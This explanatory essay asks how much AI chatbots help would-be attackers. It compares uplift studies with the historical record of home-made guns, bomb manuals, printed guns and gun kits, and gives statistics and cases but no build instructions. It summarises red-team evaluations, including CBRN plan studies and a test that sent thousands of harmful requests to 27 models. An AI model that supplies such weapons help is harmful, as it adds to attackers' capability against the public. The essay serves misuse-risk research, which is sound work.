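# How much does AI help attackers? Testing claims against the record of improvised weapons

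## What is AI uplift, and what should it be compared with?

In research on AI misuse, uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do without it. AI developers and governments use the idea to judge whether chatbots make violent attacks easier, and much of the dispute is about what to compare the chatbots with. On January 1, 2025, the US Army Special Forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. The blast slightly injured seven people and left the hotel almost undamaged, according to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, replied in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las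 Vegas attack, police say* that the chatbot had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet. Measuring uplift in this case would mean estimating what he could have done without the chatbot.

Answering that requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI, all else being equal. A trained soldier with the same intentions and only a search engine might have done much the same thing, taken longer, or given up. Nobody can rerun the week without the chatbot to find out. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found experts divided on whether the chatbot's role should raise concern.

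Researchers get around the problem by comparing groups of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments that assign AI access at random, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift" because AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. It also documents how loosely organizations use "uplift", so two reports of it may refer to different measurements. The research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

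To help attackers, AI would have to relieve a bottleneck, which is a step in preparing an attack that stops many attackers and that, if made easier, would noticeably raise the success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work on cyberattacks by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts any step taking at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the probability of getting through each step. That seems the better guide for guns and bombs, because a purchase that takes almost none of an attacker's resources can still end a plot if the shopkeeper reports it to the police.

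One possible bottleneck for attackers is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice or a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. Someone can read an accurate account of how to throw a clay pot and still watch the pot collapse. A chatbot could help a great deal if past attackers failed because they lacked information. If they lacked tacit knowledge instead, the help depends on whether conversation can do part of a teacher's work. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, suspects that it can. In Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), he contrasted finding a manual with having "a bomb-making coach". His view is plausible, but he infers it from how chatbots converse, and his remarks cite no test of what their users can then build.

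### Two baselines

The search baseline is what a person can achieve with public sources such as web search. Experimenters give one group a model and another a search engine, set both the same task and compare the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the usual comparison in studies of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Company policy also uses this baseline. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably.

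The historical baseline is how often attackers tried, succeeded and caused harm before AI assistance was available. Murray and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, build such a baseline into their method. They first estimate the risk without language models, relying on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and only then ask how AI would alter each part of the estimate. For deliberate misuse the parts multiply:

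*harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measured uplift can depend on the baseline. Suppose novices answer 20 percent of a set of technical questions correctly with a search engine and 80 percent with a chatbot. That is a fourfold gain over the search baseline. Now suppose the historical record holds 100 people who tried to make the weapon in question. Ten failed because they never understood what to do, 80 understood but failed later because they could not get materials, botched the work or were arrested, and ten succeeded. If a chatbot had given the first ten the understanding they lacked, they would have faced the same later obstacles as the other 90, of whom one in nine succeeded. They would therefore have added about one success, raising the total from ten to about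 eleven.

The calculation assumes that the ten people who overcame their ignorance with the chatbot's help are as able as everyone else, and that the chatbot doesn't help with the later obstacles. A model that also improved people's workmanship would have a larger effect. Still, a real fourfold gain changed the outcome by only about a tenth, because most people failed for reasons other than ignorance.

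An increase of a tenth can still mean many more attacks. If 10,000 people try, the same improvement adds about 110 successful attacks. The number of people trying can also change. Suppose the chatbot makes nobody more skilled but makes the project look manageable, so that 150 people try instead of 100. Successes rise from ten to 15, a bigger increase than from removing all the confusion. Murray and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which improves the quality of an attack, from throughput uplift, which increases the number of attacks. An experiment that recruits participants and assigns them a task cannot measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the experimenter has already fixed that number.

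Small gains are also hard to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most hands-on studies will be too small to have much statistical power. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a trial with 30 people in each group has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a moderate effect. A study can therefore find "no significant difference" even when AI provides a gain that would matter across thousands of attempts.

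One weakness of the historical baseline is that it is not a control group. Encrypted messaging and cheap 3D printers also changed what attackers could do, so a rise in attacks after chatbots appeared could have any of several causes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating a measurement taken beforehand as a substitute for a randomized comparison. The record can still help check whether estimates of scale are realistic. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model of AI risk predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures for real-world harm show no effect, someone should review the model.

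### Four things that people call uplift

A claim of uplift may refer to a better answer, a better plan, a working weapon or more harm. These come roughly in that order as an attack develops, and writers easily confuse them.

Better answers are the easiest form of uplift to test, because no human user has to take part. Inquirer reported in July 2026 that Tech Against Terrorism had sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 AI models and rated 32 percent of the results as genuinely usable. That rating covers only the text the models produced. A user still has to ask the right question, notice when the reply is wrong and act on it, and a model's high score on a fixed set of test questions does not imply that its users will perform better on real tasks.

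Testing the plans that people write with a model's help measures the user as well as the model. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited people with a little relevant education, or sometimes none for nuclear scenarios, to write plans for mass-casualty attacks. Some used an AI model and others only a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction across the CBRN domains, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. Even within one study of the same model, then, good instruction usually did not lead to a confirmed improvement in the plans.

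The specialists in that study estimated how likely each written plan was to succeed, but such estimates can overstate a novice's practical skill. Turning a good plan into a working weapon also takes materials, tools and tacit knowledge, so researchers use hands-on laboratory studies as a separate kind of evidence. Those studies are slow and small, and for guns and bombs the historical record of what makers managed to produce has to serve much of the same purpose.

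Even a working weapon may do little harm, because it may never leave the house or may injure few people. It may also replace a worse one. An attacker who would have bought a factory-made gun but instead spends months making a bad one at home has, if anything, become less dangerous. Counting cases does not show how much AI helps attackers either. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. That is a count of use, which will rise as chatbots become more common. In the *Inquirer* article, Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says he expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but he does not think one can say that AI will cause many more attacks or that an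 attack will succeed purely because of it.

Finding that a chatbot's answers are no better than a competent web search does not rule out added harm, because the chatbot could still save time or encourage someone who was wavering. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, and says the change is in "speed, ease and comprehensiveness".

### The marginal risk argument

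The demand for a baseline entered this debate largely through a dispute about open-weight models, which are AI models whose files anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. Some researchers had warned that such models would help people make biological weapons or run scams. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that researchers should estimate marginal risk, which is how much these models add to the danger that already exists with closed models or older technology such as web search. They noted that open models could provide accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet. Accuracy alone therefore could not show that open models added risk.

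In the framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first names the threat and the attacker, then describes the existing risk and defenses without open models. The analyst then gives evidence that the models add to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete analysis may be right, but cannot by itself demonstrate an increase in risk.

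The argument does not always lead to a reassuring conclusion. The same researchers found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws, but a considerable one for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts do what had previously taken some skill with photo-editing software. Both findings apply to the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected such risks to change as models and defenses improved. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for threats that nobody has yet thought of.

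The more lasting difficulty is choosing the baseline, because some choices hide a growing risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, describes developers whose safety frameworks let them relax their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose each new model adds 5 percent to the risk that existed just before its release. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the total risk has risen by 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of AI risks, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers do not share a baseline, since some compare with human performance, some with their own last model and some with a competitor's.

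A baseline set at a date before AI assistance does not creep upward in this way, but the search baseline can if people in the "search only" group quietly consult a chatbot or the search engine starts to supply AI-written answers. Either baseline would improve on common practice. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with what was already available.

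### Why improvised weapons make a useful comparison

A historical baseline needs history, and for CBRN weapons there is mercifully little of it. Home-made guns and bombs have a long record. An improvised weapon is a gun or bomb that someone makes outside licensed industry, whatever its quality, and the category covers objects with little in common:

- A craft-made gun is one that a maker, often a skilled artisan, produces largely by hand and in small numbers.
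- A zip gun is a crude home-made gun that usually fires a single shot.
- A privately made firearm is one that an individual assembles from a kit, parts or printed components, usually without a serial number.
- An improvised bomb, or improvised explosive device (IED), is an explosive device that someone produces outside military or commercial manufacture.

These differences affect what AI could add. An artisan with twenty years of experience already has the tacit knowledge and little need of a chatbot. Someone assembling a kit needs much less skill than someone making the parts. Most claims about uplift concern a lone beginner who has neither the tacit knowledge nor a kit.

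Improvised weapons are old, and police, criminologists and terrorism researchers have documented them widely. Manuals for making them circulated in print and then online long before AI. Dass and other experts say that a would-be attacker can still find information on bombs and 3D-printed guns fairly easily without a chatbot. Because past makers could, in principle, get instructions, a lack of information is a weaker explanation for their failures than it would be for a weapon whose workings were secret.

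A model that sorts and explains public information could help a beginner without revealing anything new. Public instructions may be wrong, and a beginner may be unable to tell a sound source from a bad one or to follow either. How much this help matters depends on how many past makers of improvised weapons failed for these reasons rather than for others.

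## How common are home-made guns, and who makes them?

Home-made guns are common in much of the world. Where they are most common, the people who carry them usually bought them rather than made them. In *Beyond State Control*, a study for the research centre Small Arms Survey, Hays and Jenzen-Jones (2018) had too little data to estimate the worldwide total of improvised and craft-made weapons, but thought it was "doubtless in the millions". That would still be a small fraction of all guns.

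UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sent a questionnaire about craft-made weapons to every UN member state in 2023 and 2024. *Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni 2024) reports that 80 governments replied and 58 of them knew of people making or using such weapons in their country. Forty-four reported handguns and 38 reported shotguns, but only 15 reported sub-machine guns or machine guns. More than a hundred governments did not reply, so the number of affected countries is probably well above 58.

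Counting countries hides big differences in scale. A country where police once found a converted pistol counts the same as Ghana, where gunsmiths make about 200,000 illegal guns a year, according to an estimate that Vecchioni cites. Joly and Shaban (2023), in *Between Tradition and the Law*, cite an estimate of about 11 million guns in civilian hands in all of West Africa. At 200,000 a year, Ghanaian gunsmiths would make two million guns in ten years, nearly a fifth of the region's stock if the guns lasted and stayed in the region. This is possible, since Ghanaian guns also sell in neighboring countries, but a single estimate is thin support for so large a share, and this one is hard to check because the gunsmiths hide from the police.

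### What share of guns are home-made?

Nigeria has some of the most detailed figures, but they vary widely depending on which guns or owners are counted. *Handmade and Deadly* (Nowak and Gsell 2018) reports preliminary results from a 2016 household survey, in which 17 percent of rural gun owners and 10 percent of urban ones had a craft-made weapon. Nigerian police seized 584 guns between January and May 2017, of which 287, or 49 percent, were locally made. In newspaper reports of seizures from 2014 to 2017, craft-made guns outnumbered factory-made ones by 1,150 to 409. Nowak and Gsell also asked police officers and other specialists what share of gun crime involved craft-made weapons. Their estimates ranged from 32 percent in Adamawa state to 69 percent in Plateau state, but only 59 people answered the question.

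Craft-made guns make up a clearly larger share of the guns Nigerian police seize than of the guns Nigerians say they own. Criminals may favor them because they are cheap. Owners may also have hidden unlicensed guns from interviewers, or police may find it easier to disarm a villager with an old hunting gun than a gang with rifles. The figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The usual figure for Ghana is that 90 percent of guns used in armed robberies are craft-made. Joly and Shaban trace it to a 2017 statement by the interior minister, Ambrose Dery, and warn that the Small Arms Survey has not analyzed the data behind it. Global Initiative (2017), a publication on organized crime, also gives "almost 90%", but this may repeat the same claim. The publication also reports that nearly 60 percent of the illegal guns circulating in south-eastern Nigeria were made locally, a figure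 from a government forum in 2015.

Indian police seized more than 53,000 guns in 2015. Most were crude or "country-made", and the fewest were licensed or factory-made, according to Newslaundry's *Uttar Pradesh accounted for 45% of all illegal weapons seized* (2017). Police in Uttar Pradesh seized more than 24,000 guns, while those in all the southern states together seized fewer than 1,000. In one Delhi district, the guns that police recovered in the first eight months of 2024 were 37 *kattas* (crude local pistols) and five other country-made pistols, according to The Patriot's *Delhi*.

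Australia seems to be at the other extreme. A national program there traces the history of guns in police hands, and illicit manufacture accounted for only 1.7 percent of the guns it traced in 2015–16, according to the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Illicit Firearms in Australia* (2020).

| Place and year | Home-made share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2013 | 98% | Guns that police took from robbery suspects | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
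| Ghana, 2017 | 90% | Guns in armed robberies, by a minister's estimate | Joly and Shaban |
| United Kingdom, 2011–12 | About 80% | Guns in crime, counting converted ones as home-made | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
| Nigeria, January–May 2017 | 49% | Guns that police seized | Nowak and Gsell |
| São Paulo, Brazil, 2011–12 | 48% | Sub-machine guns that police recovered | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
| Buenos Aires, Argentina, 2014 | 20% | Guns that provincial police seized | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
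| Minas Gerais, Brazil, 2014 | 15% | Guns that police seized | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
| New South Wales, Australia, 2014 | At least 10% | Guns from serious crime investigations | Hays and Jenzen-Jones |
| Australia, 2015–16 | 1.7% | Illicit guns that the national program traced | Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission |

Hardly any two rows in the table measure the same thing, so the table is not a ranking. The 48 percent for São Paulo covers only sub-machine guns, which civilians can rarely buy legally anywhere, while the 15 percent for Minas Gerais, also in Brazil, covers guns of every kind.

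The Australian figure of 1.7 percent is also too low to show where a criminal would get a gun today, because it is a share of all traced guns, including those that slipped out of legal control decades ago and many whose history nobody could establish. The commission lists four ways in which guns still reach criminals: 8.5 percent of the traced guns were stolen, 1.7 percent were illicitly made, 1 percent were smuggled in and 1 percent went missing in transfers between states. Home-made guns are about one in seven of these recent and known cases, which is a better measure and much closer to the figure for New South Wales.

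### What the counts leave out

Researchers disagree on what counts as a home-made gun. Hays and Jenzen-Jones exclude converted guns, such as starting pistols altered to fire live rounds, from their study, yet the British figure they quote includes them. Vecchioni counts conversions as craft production, along with reactivated, kit-built and printed guns. The definition makes a large difference in Europe. Dutch police estimate that about 40 percent of the 5,000 guns they seize each year are converted or modified, according to Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR's *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (2024), and a count of only guns built from scratch would exclude all of these.

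Police can also mistake a home-made gun for a factory one. In Danao, a Philippine city with a gun trade dating back to Spanish rule, the best gunsmiths copy well-known pistols so closely that officers sometimes record the copies as genuine. These copies even carry the original manufacturer's logo and a false serial number. Any estimate of the home-made share of crime guns in the Philippines would therefore tend to be too low, as would estimates for places that import Danao's guns, including Australia and the United States.

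These shares count only guns that police recover, and there is no good reason to think that other guns resemble them. A robber may throw away a cheap gun and keep an expensive one, and a hunter in a remote village may never meet a police officer.

A single police operation can also give a misleading picture. Australian and New Zealand forces seized more than 1,000 illicit guns and parts in late 2025, SBS reported, and 281 were printed or privately made. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (2026) describes the 281 as "firearms or firearm parts", so the figure cannot be compared with a count of whole guns. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Media statement* on illicit firearms describes the guns linked to organized crime as mostly factory-made weapons that criminals stole or otherwise diverted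 from legal owners.

Some published figures are not credible. Trust Radio's *How underground gunsmiths drive Nigeria’s insecurity* states that more than 500 million illegal small arms circulate in West Africa, 40 percent of them in Nigeria. That is over 45 times the estimate of civilian guns, legal and illegal, that Joly and Shaban cite for the region. Counts of gunsmiths are not much more reliable. They range from 106 in Burkina Faso in 2014 to 343 in Mali in 2008, and Joly and Shaban note that most of the censuses do not explain how officials counted or defined a gunsmith.

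Home-made guns appear to make up a large share of gun crime in some countries and a small share in others, but the data are not good enough to compare countries precisely or to establish a trend over time.

### Do home-made guns fill a gap in supply?

Hays and Jenzen-Jones think necessity explains the "vast majority" of cases, and that people mostly turn to home-made guns when they cannot get or afford factory ones. Insurgents, for example, generally replace the guns they make with captured or smuggled weapons when they can. In 2004 a Chechen separatist in Grozny killed two Russian officers with a craft-made sub-machine gun and immediately took their weapons. The Dozo, traditional hunters in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali, carry artisan-made guns in peacetime, but Joly and Shaban report that they have acquired automatic and semi-automatic factory guns during conflicts.

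Gun controls can also push criminals toward home-made weapons. Trust Radio reports that Nigerian security agents argue that tighter border controls, meant to stop gun smuggling, sent criminals to local gunsmiths instead. Hays and Jenzen-Jones similarly think strict gun laws in rich countries have encouraged criminals to use improvised and craft-made weapons.

Strict laws cannot be the whole explanation, though. Britain and Australia both restrict guns tightly, yet their figures are far apart even after allowing for the converted guns in the British total. One plausible reason is that Australian criminals can get other guns. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimates that the country has 260,000 illicit guns, some of which belong to otherwise law-abiding people who never surrendered them after the law changed in 1996. All but about 10,000 are long guns, which are hard for a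 robber to hide. If home-made guns fill gaps in supply, those in Australia should be mainly small and concealable, and the commission's examples are pen guns, key-ring guns and sub-machine guns. Prices also suggest a shortage. According to Hays and Jenzen-Jones, a sub-machine gun that costs as little as 400 Australian dollars in the Philippines sells for between 5,000 and 15,000 in Australia.

Workshops in Brazil have sold craft-made sub-machine guns for about twice the price of better factory models. Their buyers paid this because they could not buy a gun in a shop. A Brazilian investigator explained that the clandestine guns were expensive because they were easy to get and came without restrictions. The demand for home-made guns therefore depends on whether a particular person can get a factory gun, however many there are in the country. This also helps explain why American teenagers made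 their own guns in a country full of them.

In the 1950s, zip guns became so common among teenage gangs in American cities that several states passed laws against them. Hays and Jenzen-Jones describe how the know-how spread between gangs and between cities. The guns were often wildly inaccurate and frequently injured the shooter, although gang members also wounded and killed others with them. Boys with no training in gunmaking could evidently make a gun that fired, but not a reliable one. They seem to have lacked skill, decent equipment or access to a real gun more than the basic idea of how to make a zip gun.

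We don't know from this history how many boys tried to make a zip gun and gave up, or what share of gang shootings involved one. If the supply explanation is right, gangs should have dropped zip guns as soon as cheap factory handguns reached them. Someone with access to arrest records from several cities could check whether they did, which would test the explanation better than most of the comparisons between countries.

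The supply explanation has exceptions. In an Ivorian study cited by Joly and Shaban, most gunsmiths said the price of factory guns did not affect their sales because their customers were mainly hunters and farmers, a separate market. But gunsmiths in Mali said demand rose when factory guns became expensive. In eastern Ukraine, fighters used improvised and craft-made weapons even though they had plenty of military ones. Some criminals choose home-made guns because police cannot easily trace them, which is also part of the appeal of kit-built guns in the United States, where factory guns are easy to buy.

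Nearly all of this evidence concerns which guns people buy and carry. There is much less direct support for the narrower claim that a would-be shooter who can get a gun elsewhere seldom makes one himself. The Australian commission comes closest to testing that claim. In the years after instructions for a printed gun appeared online, it found three attempts to make one in Australia, none of which had produced a working gun when police arrived. Over the same period, it traced almost 1,000 factory-made handguns. The difference is large enough to be informative, but the comparison covers only attempts that police discovered, at a time when the technology was new.

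### The artisan and his customers

Vecchioni points out that some people only make guns, some only use them and some do both. Gunsmiths are the clearest case of people who only make them. Governments that answered UNIDIR's questionnaire listed gunsmiths only as producers, but listed criminals, hunters and armed groups as both producers and users.

Nowak and Gsell interviewed 23 gunmakers in Nigeria, 11 of whom earned most of their income from guns. One pistol maker had trained for more than a year under an experienced gunmaker. In December 2016 he traveled to Lagos to meet a surge in demand and made as many as 30 pistols. He had since trained three other people and was teaching two apprentices. Organized crime groups can make guns on a larger scale. A workshop that police raided in São Paulo in 2002 had been producing about 50 sub-machine guns a month.

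Most customers seem to buy craft-made guns for self-defense or hunting. When Nowak and Gsell asked producers, police and other specialists about the guns' main purpose in Nigeria, 42 percent named self-defense, 22 percent named hunting, and fewer than 10 percent named crime. These are the opinions of people the researchers picked for their knowledge of the trade, and gunmakers have an obvious motive to understate criminal use. Still, demand appeared to depend on how unsafe people felt. Gunmakers reported a strong increase in Adamawa, where people were arming against the insurgent group Boko Haram, and a strong decrease in Anambra, where security had improved and gunmakers were more afraid of arrest.

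Gunmakers learn the trade from their fathers or as apprentices, and written instructions play little part. Joly and Shaban drew on discussion groups in Sierra Leone in which 35 of 50 gunsmiths and blacksmiths said they were illiterate. Only a few of the Nigerian gunmakers, all young and from one state, mentioned learning from the internet. They had already trained in metalwork at technical schools and used the internet to refine their work.

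Most of the world's home-made guns are therefore a poor guide to what AI could add. The customer would still need money and an introduction even if a chatbot explained gunmaking perfectly. The artisan already has the skill, although AI might help him a little, much as the internet helped those young Nigerians. Because he supplies many people, even a small improvement could reach all his customers. But the gunmakers in Anambra lost business because fewer people wanted guns, and better advice on making them would not have changed that.

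None of the shares in the table separates out guns made by lone beginners who cannot buy a gun and know no gunsmith. Of the guns that Nigerian police seize, 49 percent are craft-made, but a fairly small number of skilled men may have made them. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many other Nigerians could make a gun if they tried, or how easily a novice could do so.

### Two men who armed themselves

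Two attacks by lone gun makers in the years just before chatbots became widely available had very different results. On October 9, 2019, Stephan Balliet tried to storm a synagogue in Halle, in eastern Germany, where about 50 people had gathered for Yom Kippur. He had been arming himself for several years. He failed to get through the locked door, and his home-made guns jammed repeatedly. He shot dead two people nearby, a woman in the street and a man in a kebab shop, before police caught him.

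On July 8, 2022, Tetsuya Yamagami approached former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe from behind during Abe's campaign speech in Nara. Yamagami had worked on home-made guns for more than a year. His first shot missed, and his second, a few seconds later, killed Abe. The joint paper by the Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR cites the assassination as an example of what an attacker can do with even the most rudimentary craft-made gun.

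Yamagami may have been the better gunmaker, but the two men also needed different things from their weapons. Balliet wanted to kill many people and had to get into a building first, so every stoppage gave someone a chance to escape. Yamagami had one target, who was standing in the open a few meters away, and bodyguards who did not react in time to the first shot. A gun that is good enough for an assassination at close range may be nearly useless for a massacre. Much ordinary gun crime also happens at short range, where poor accuracy is less of a handicap. Hays and Jenzen-Jones report that British police data suggest most criminals who fire a gun are within ten meters of their target.

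Both men lived in countries where it is hard to buy a gun legally, which fits the supply explanation. Balliet is a partial exception. He wrote before the attack that he wanted to show that improvised weapons could work, so an easier source of guns might not have changed his plan.

The two cases show that a lone maker could arm himself and kill without AI, but not how often such people succeed. Both men are famous because they attacked, while people who gave up, hurt themselves or were arrested early mostly go unnoticed. The cases also cannot show whether longer preparation affects a gun's reliability, because the men, their weapons and their targets all differed.

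They also don't show how much time a chatbot would have saved. Yamagami may have spent months of his year or more stuck on problems that a good adviser could have cleared up in an afternoon. He may just as easily have spent most of it on workmanship, testing, or deciding whether to go through with it.

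## Did published designs and kits lead to more home-made weapons?

Instructions for home-made weapons became easier to get several times before chatbots existed. Each release is a rough natural experiment. If only a lack of instructions had been holding many people back, home-made weapons should have multiplied soon afterwards. People used the bomb manuals of the 1970s, an al-Qaeda magazine article from 2010 and the first printable gun files, released in 2013, but the evidence that these increased the number of attacks is thin. The figures for gun kits, which came with most of the parts, are much stronger. The number of home-made guns that American police recovered and reported to the federal government rose about twelvefold between 2017 and 2021, and kit guns were typical of the early recoveries.

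### Bomb manuals

*The Anarchist Cookbook*, the best known of the American manuals, came out in 1971, when a wave of political bombings was already under way, so it cannot have started the wave. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) cites a count of 2,500 bombings in 18 months of 1971 and 1972, many of them by radical left-wing groups, but the count doesn't show whether the book led to more bombings.

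By the mid-1990s, anyone who wanted a bomb-making manual could get one. Congress asked for a study of their availability after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and the Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 relevant publications in a cursory search of the Library of Congress. The FBI's explosives unit had collected 48 underground titles, all easy to buy, and a single website listed more than 110 texts.

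Documented use was small compared with that supply. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had found on the internet. Few people were online before the 1990s, so most of these cases probably came late in the period, within a few years of the suspects getting access. Investigators also found printed manuals among people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and in federal cases going back to the 1980s.

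Someone can own a manual without needing it, and the department itself treated possession as circumstantial evidence. In one of its clearer cases, a bombing suspect in Kansas admitted that he had worked from a popular magazine's account of a murder, so a ban on manuals would not have stopped him.

The nearest thing to evidence of a surge is an FBI survey in which American bombing incidents increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The survey did not compare this trend with the availability of instructions. The Justice Department concluded that it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, was due to the manuals, although the FBI and the federal firearms agency both expected them to keep playing "a significant role". They based that expectation on cases in which people who had manuals went on to make bombs, which leave out readers who gave up.

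Nuclear weapons are an extreme example of a weapon for which information is published but materials are hard to get. The department knew of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device since 1970, and about half included sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. It knew of nobody who had built a working device from published information. Most of the people making these threats presumably never meant to build anything, so the threats should not be counted as failed attempts.

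Congress eventually made it a crime to teach bomb-making, but the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that the law applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans one. Publishing instructions for the general public mostly remained legal, so researchers never got to see whether bombings would fall if the manuals disappeared.

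### The 2010 magazine article

In the summer of 2010, *Inspire*, an English-language magazine linked to al-Qaeda, published bomb-making instructions for sympathizers in the West. The first documented uses came within three years. In July 2011, police in Texas arrested Naser Jason Abdo, an American soldier who was planning to bomb other soldiers and had a copy of the article. Prosecutors said that one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, killing three people, had downloaded the magazine.

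Benda and Doctor credit the article with making one type of bomb especially popular among violent extremists, but they do not count the plots that used that type. A popular design may change what bombers build without increasing the number of bombers. The pair's data cover 110 cases from 2009 through 2024 in which federal prosecutors charged someone over a terrorist bomb plot or attack in the United States. Jihadist cases peaked at eight in 2015, five years after the article and near the height of the Islamic State's campaign in Iraq and Syria. Total cases fell to two in 2022 and rose to 16 in 2024, when the most common motive was hostility to public institutions and leaders.

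Copies of the article circulated throughout those years, so it can't explain the swings. Changes in how many people wanted to attack seem to explain them better. The magazine also tried to recruit its readers, so even a proven effect on the number of plots could have come from its propaganda rather than its instructions.

### Printable guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department told the group to remove them, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. If one download in a hundred had led to a gun, people would soon have made about a thousand.

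For years, police found very few printed guns. Twenty American cities recovered a total of 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to figures collected by the gun-control group Everytown and reported by Michigan Public (2025). In Quebec, printed guns made up 1 percent of the seized guns examined by the forensic laboratory each year from 2016 to 2022, then as much as 14 percent in 2023, the Small Arms Survey and its partners report. Australia had three known attempts to print a gun in the early years, and none produced a working one. Police recoveries leave out the guns that hobbyists print and keep at home, so more people have succeeded than these figures suggest.

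Uptake among criminals was slow for most of a decade, then rose quickly after printers had become cheaper and the designs more reliable. The 2013 release is a poor test of what good instructions can do, because the people who downloaded those files had much worse instructions than people have now.

The growth varies by region. In UNIDIR's survey of governments, use of 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines to make guns was growing in Western Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, but no African government reported a case. Caribbean authorities made their first seizures of printed guns in 2023.

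Some extremists have acquired printed guns. Brazilian police seized one from a neo-Nazi cell in 2022. *Privately Made Firearms*, published by ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms and explosives, describes a case in Ohio from the same year. An investigation into racist extremism among current and former members of the National Guard led police to two men who were making and selling home-made guns. One had a 3D printer and had been making guns since 2020. The other had a finished bomb and bomb-making manuals. In both countries, police found the weapons before any reported attack. The Small Arms Survey paper gives examples like these but no total, so it can't show what share of extremists who try to print a gun go on to use one.

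Printed guns can kill. Police believe that the man who shot the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan in December 2024 used one, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. Like the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the shooting was a close-range attack on one person.

### Gun kits

A gun kit supplies parts, some of them nearly finished, for the buyer to complete and assemble. Until 2022 many American sellers treated their kits as unregulated products, so buyers went through no background check and the finished guns had no serial numbers. ATF counts the privately made firearms that police recover and report to it for tracing:

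| Year | Privately made firearms | Conversion devices included | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | No figure | No figure |
| 2018 | 2,648 | No figure | No figure |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The last column is ATF's figures minus conversion devices, which are small accessories that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. They can't fire anything themselves, but ATF includes them because the law defines them as machine guns.

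Individual cities had equally steep increases. Police in Chicago recovered two home-made guns in 2016 and 455 in 2021, and police in Washington, DC, recovered three in 2017 and 346 in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*. ("Ghost gun" is the popular American name for a gun without a serial number.) But companies had been selling unfinished gun parts for years before 2017, so kits may also have spread slowly at first, which these figures don't show.

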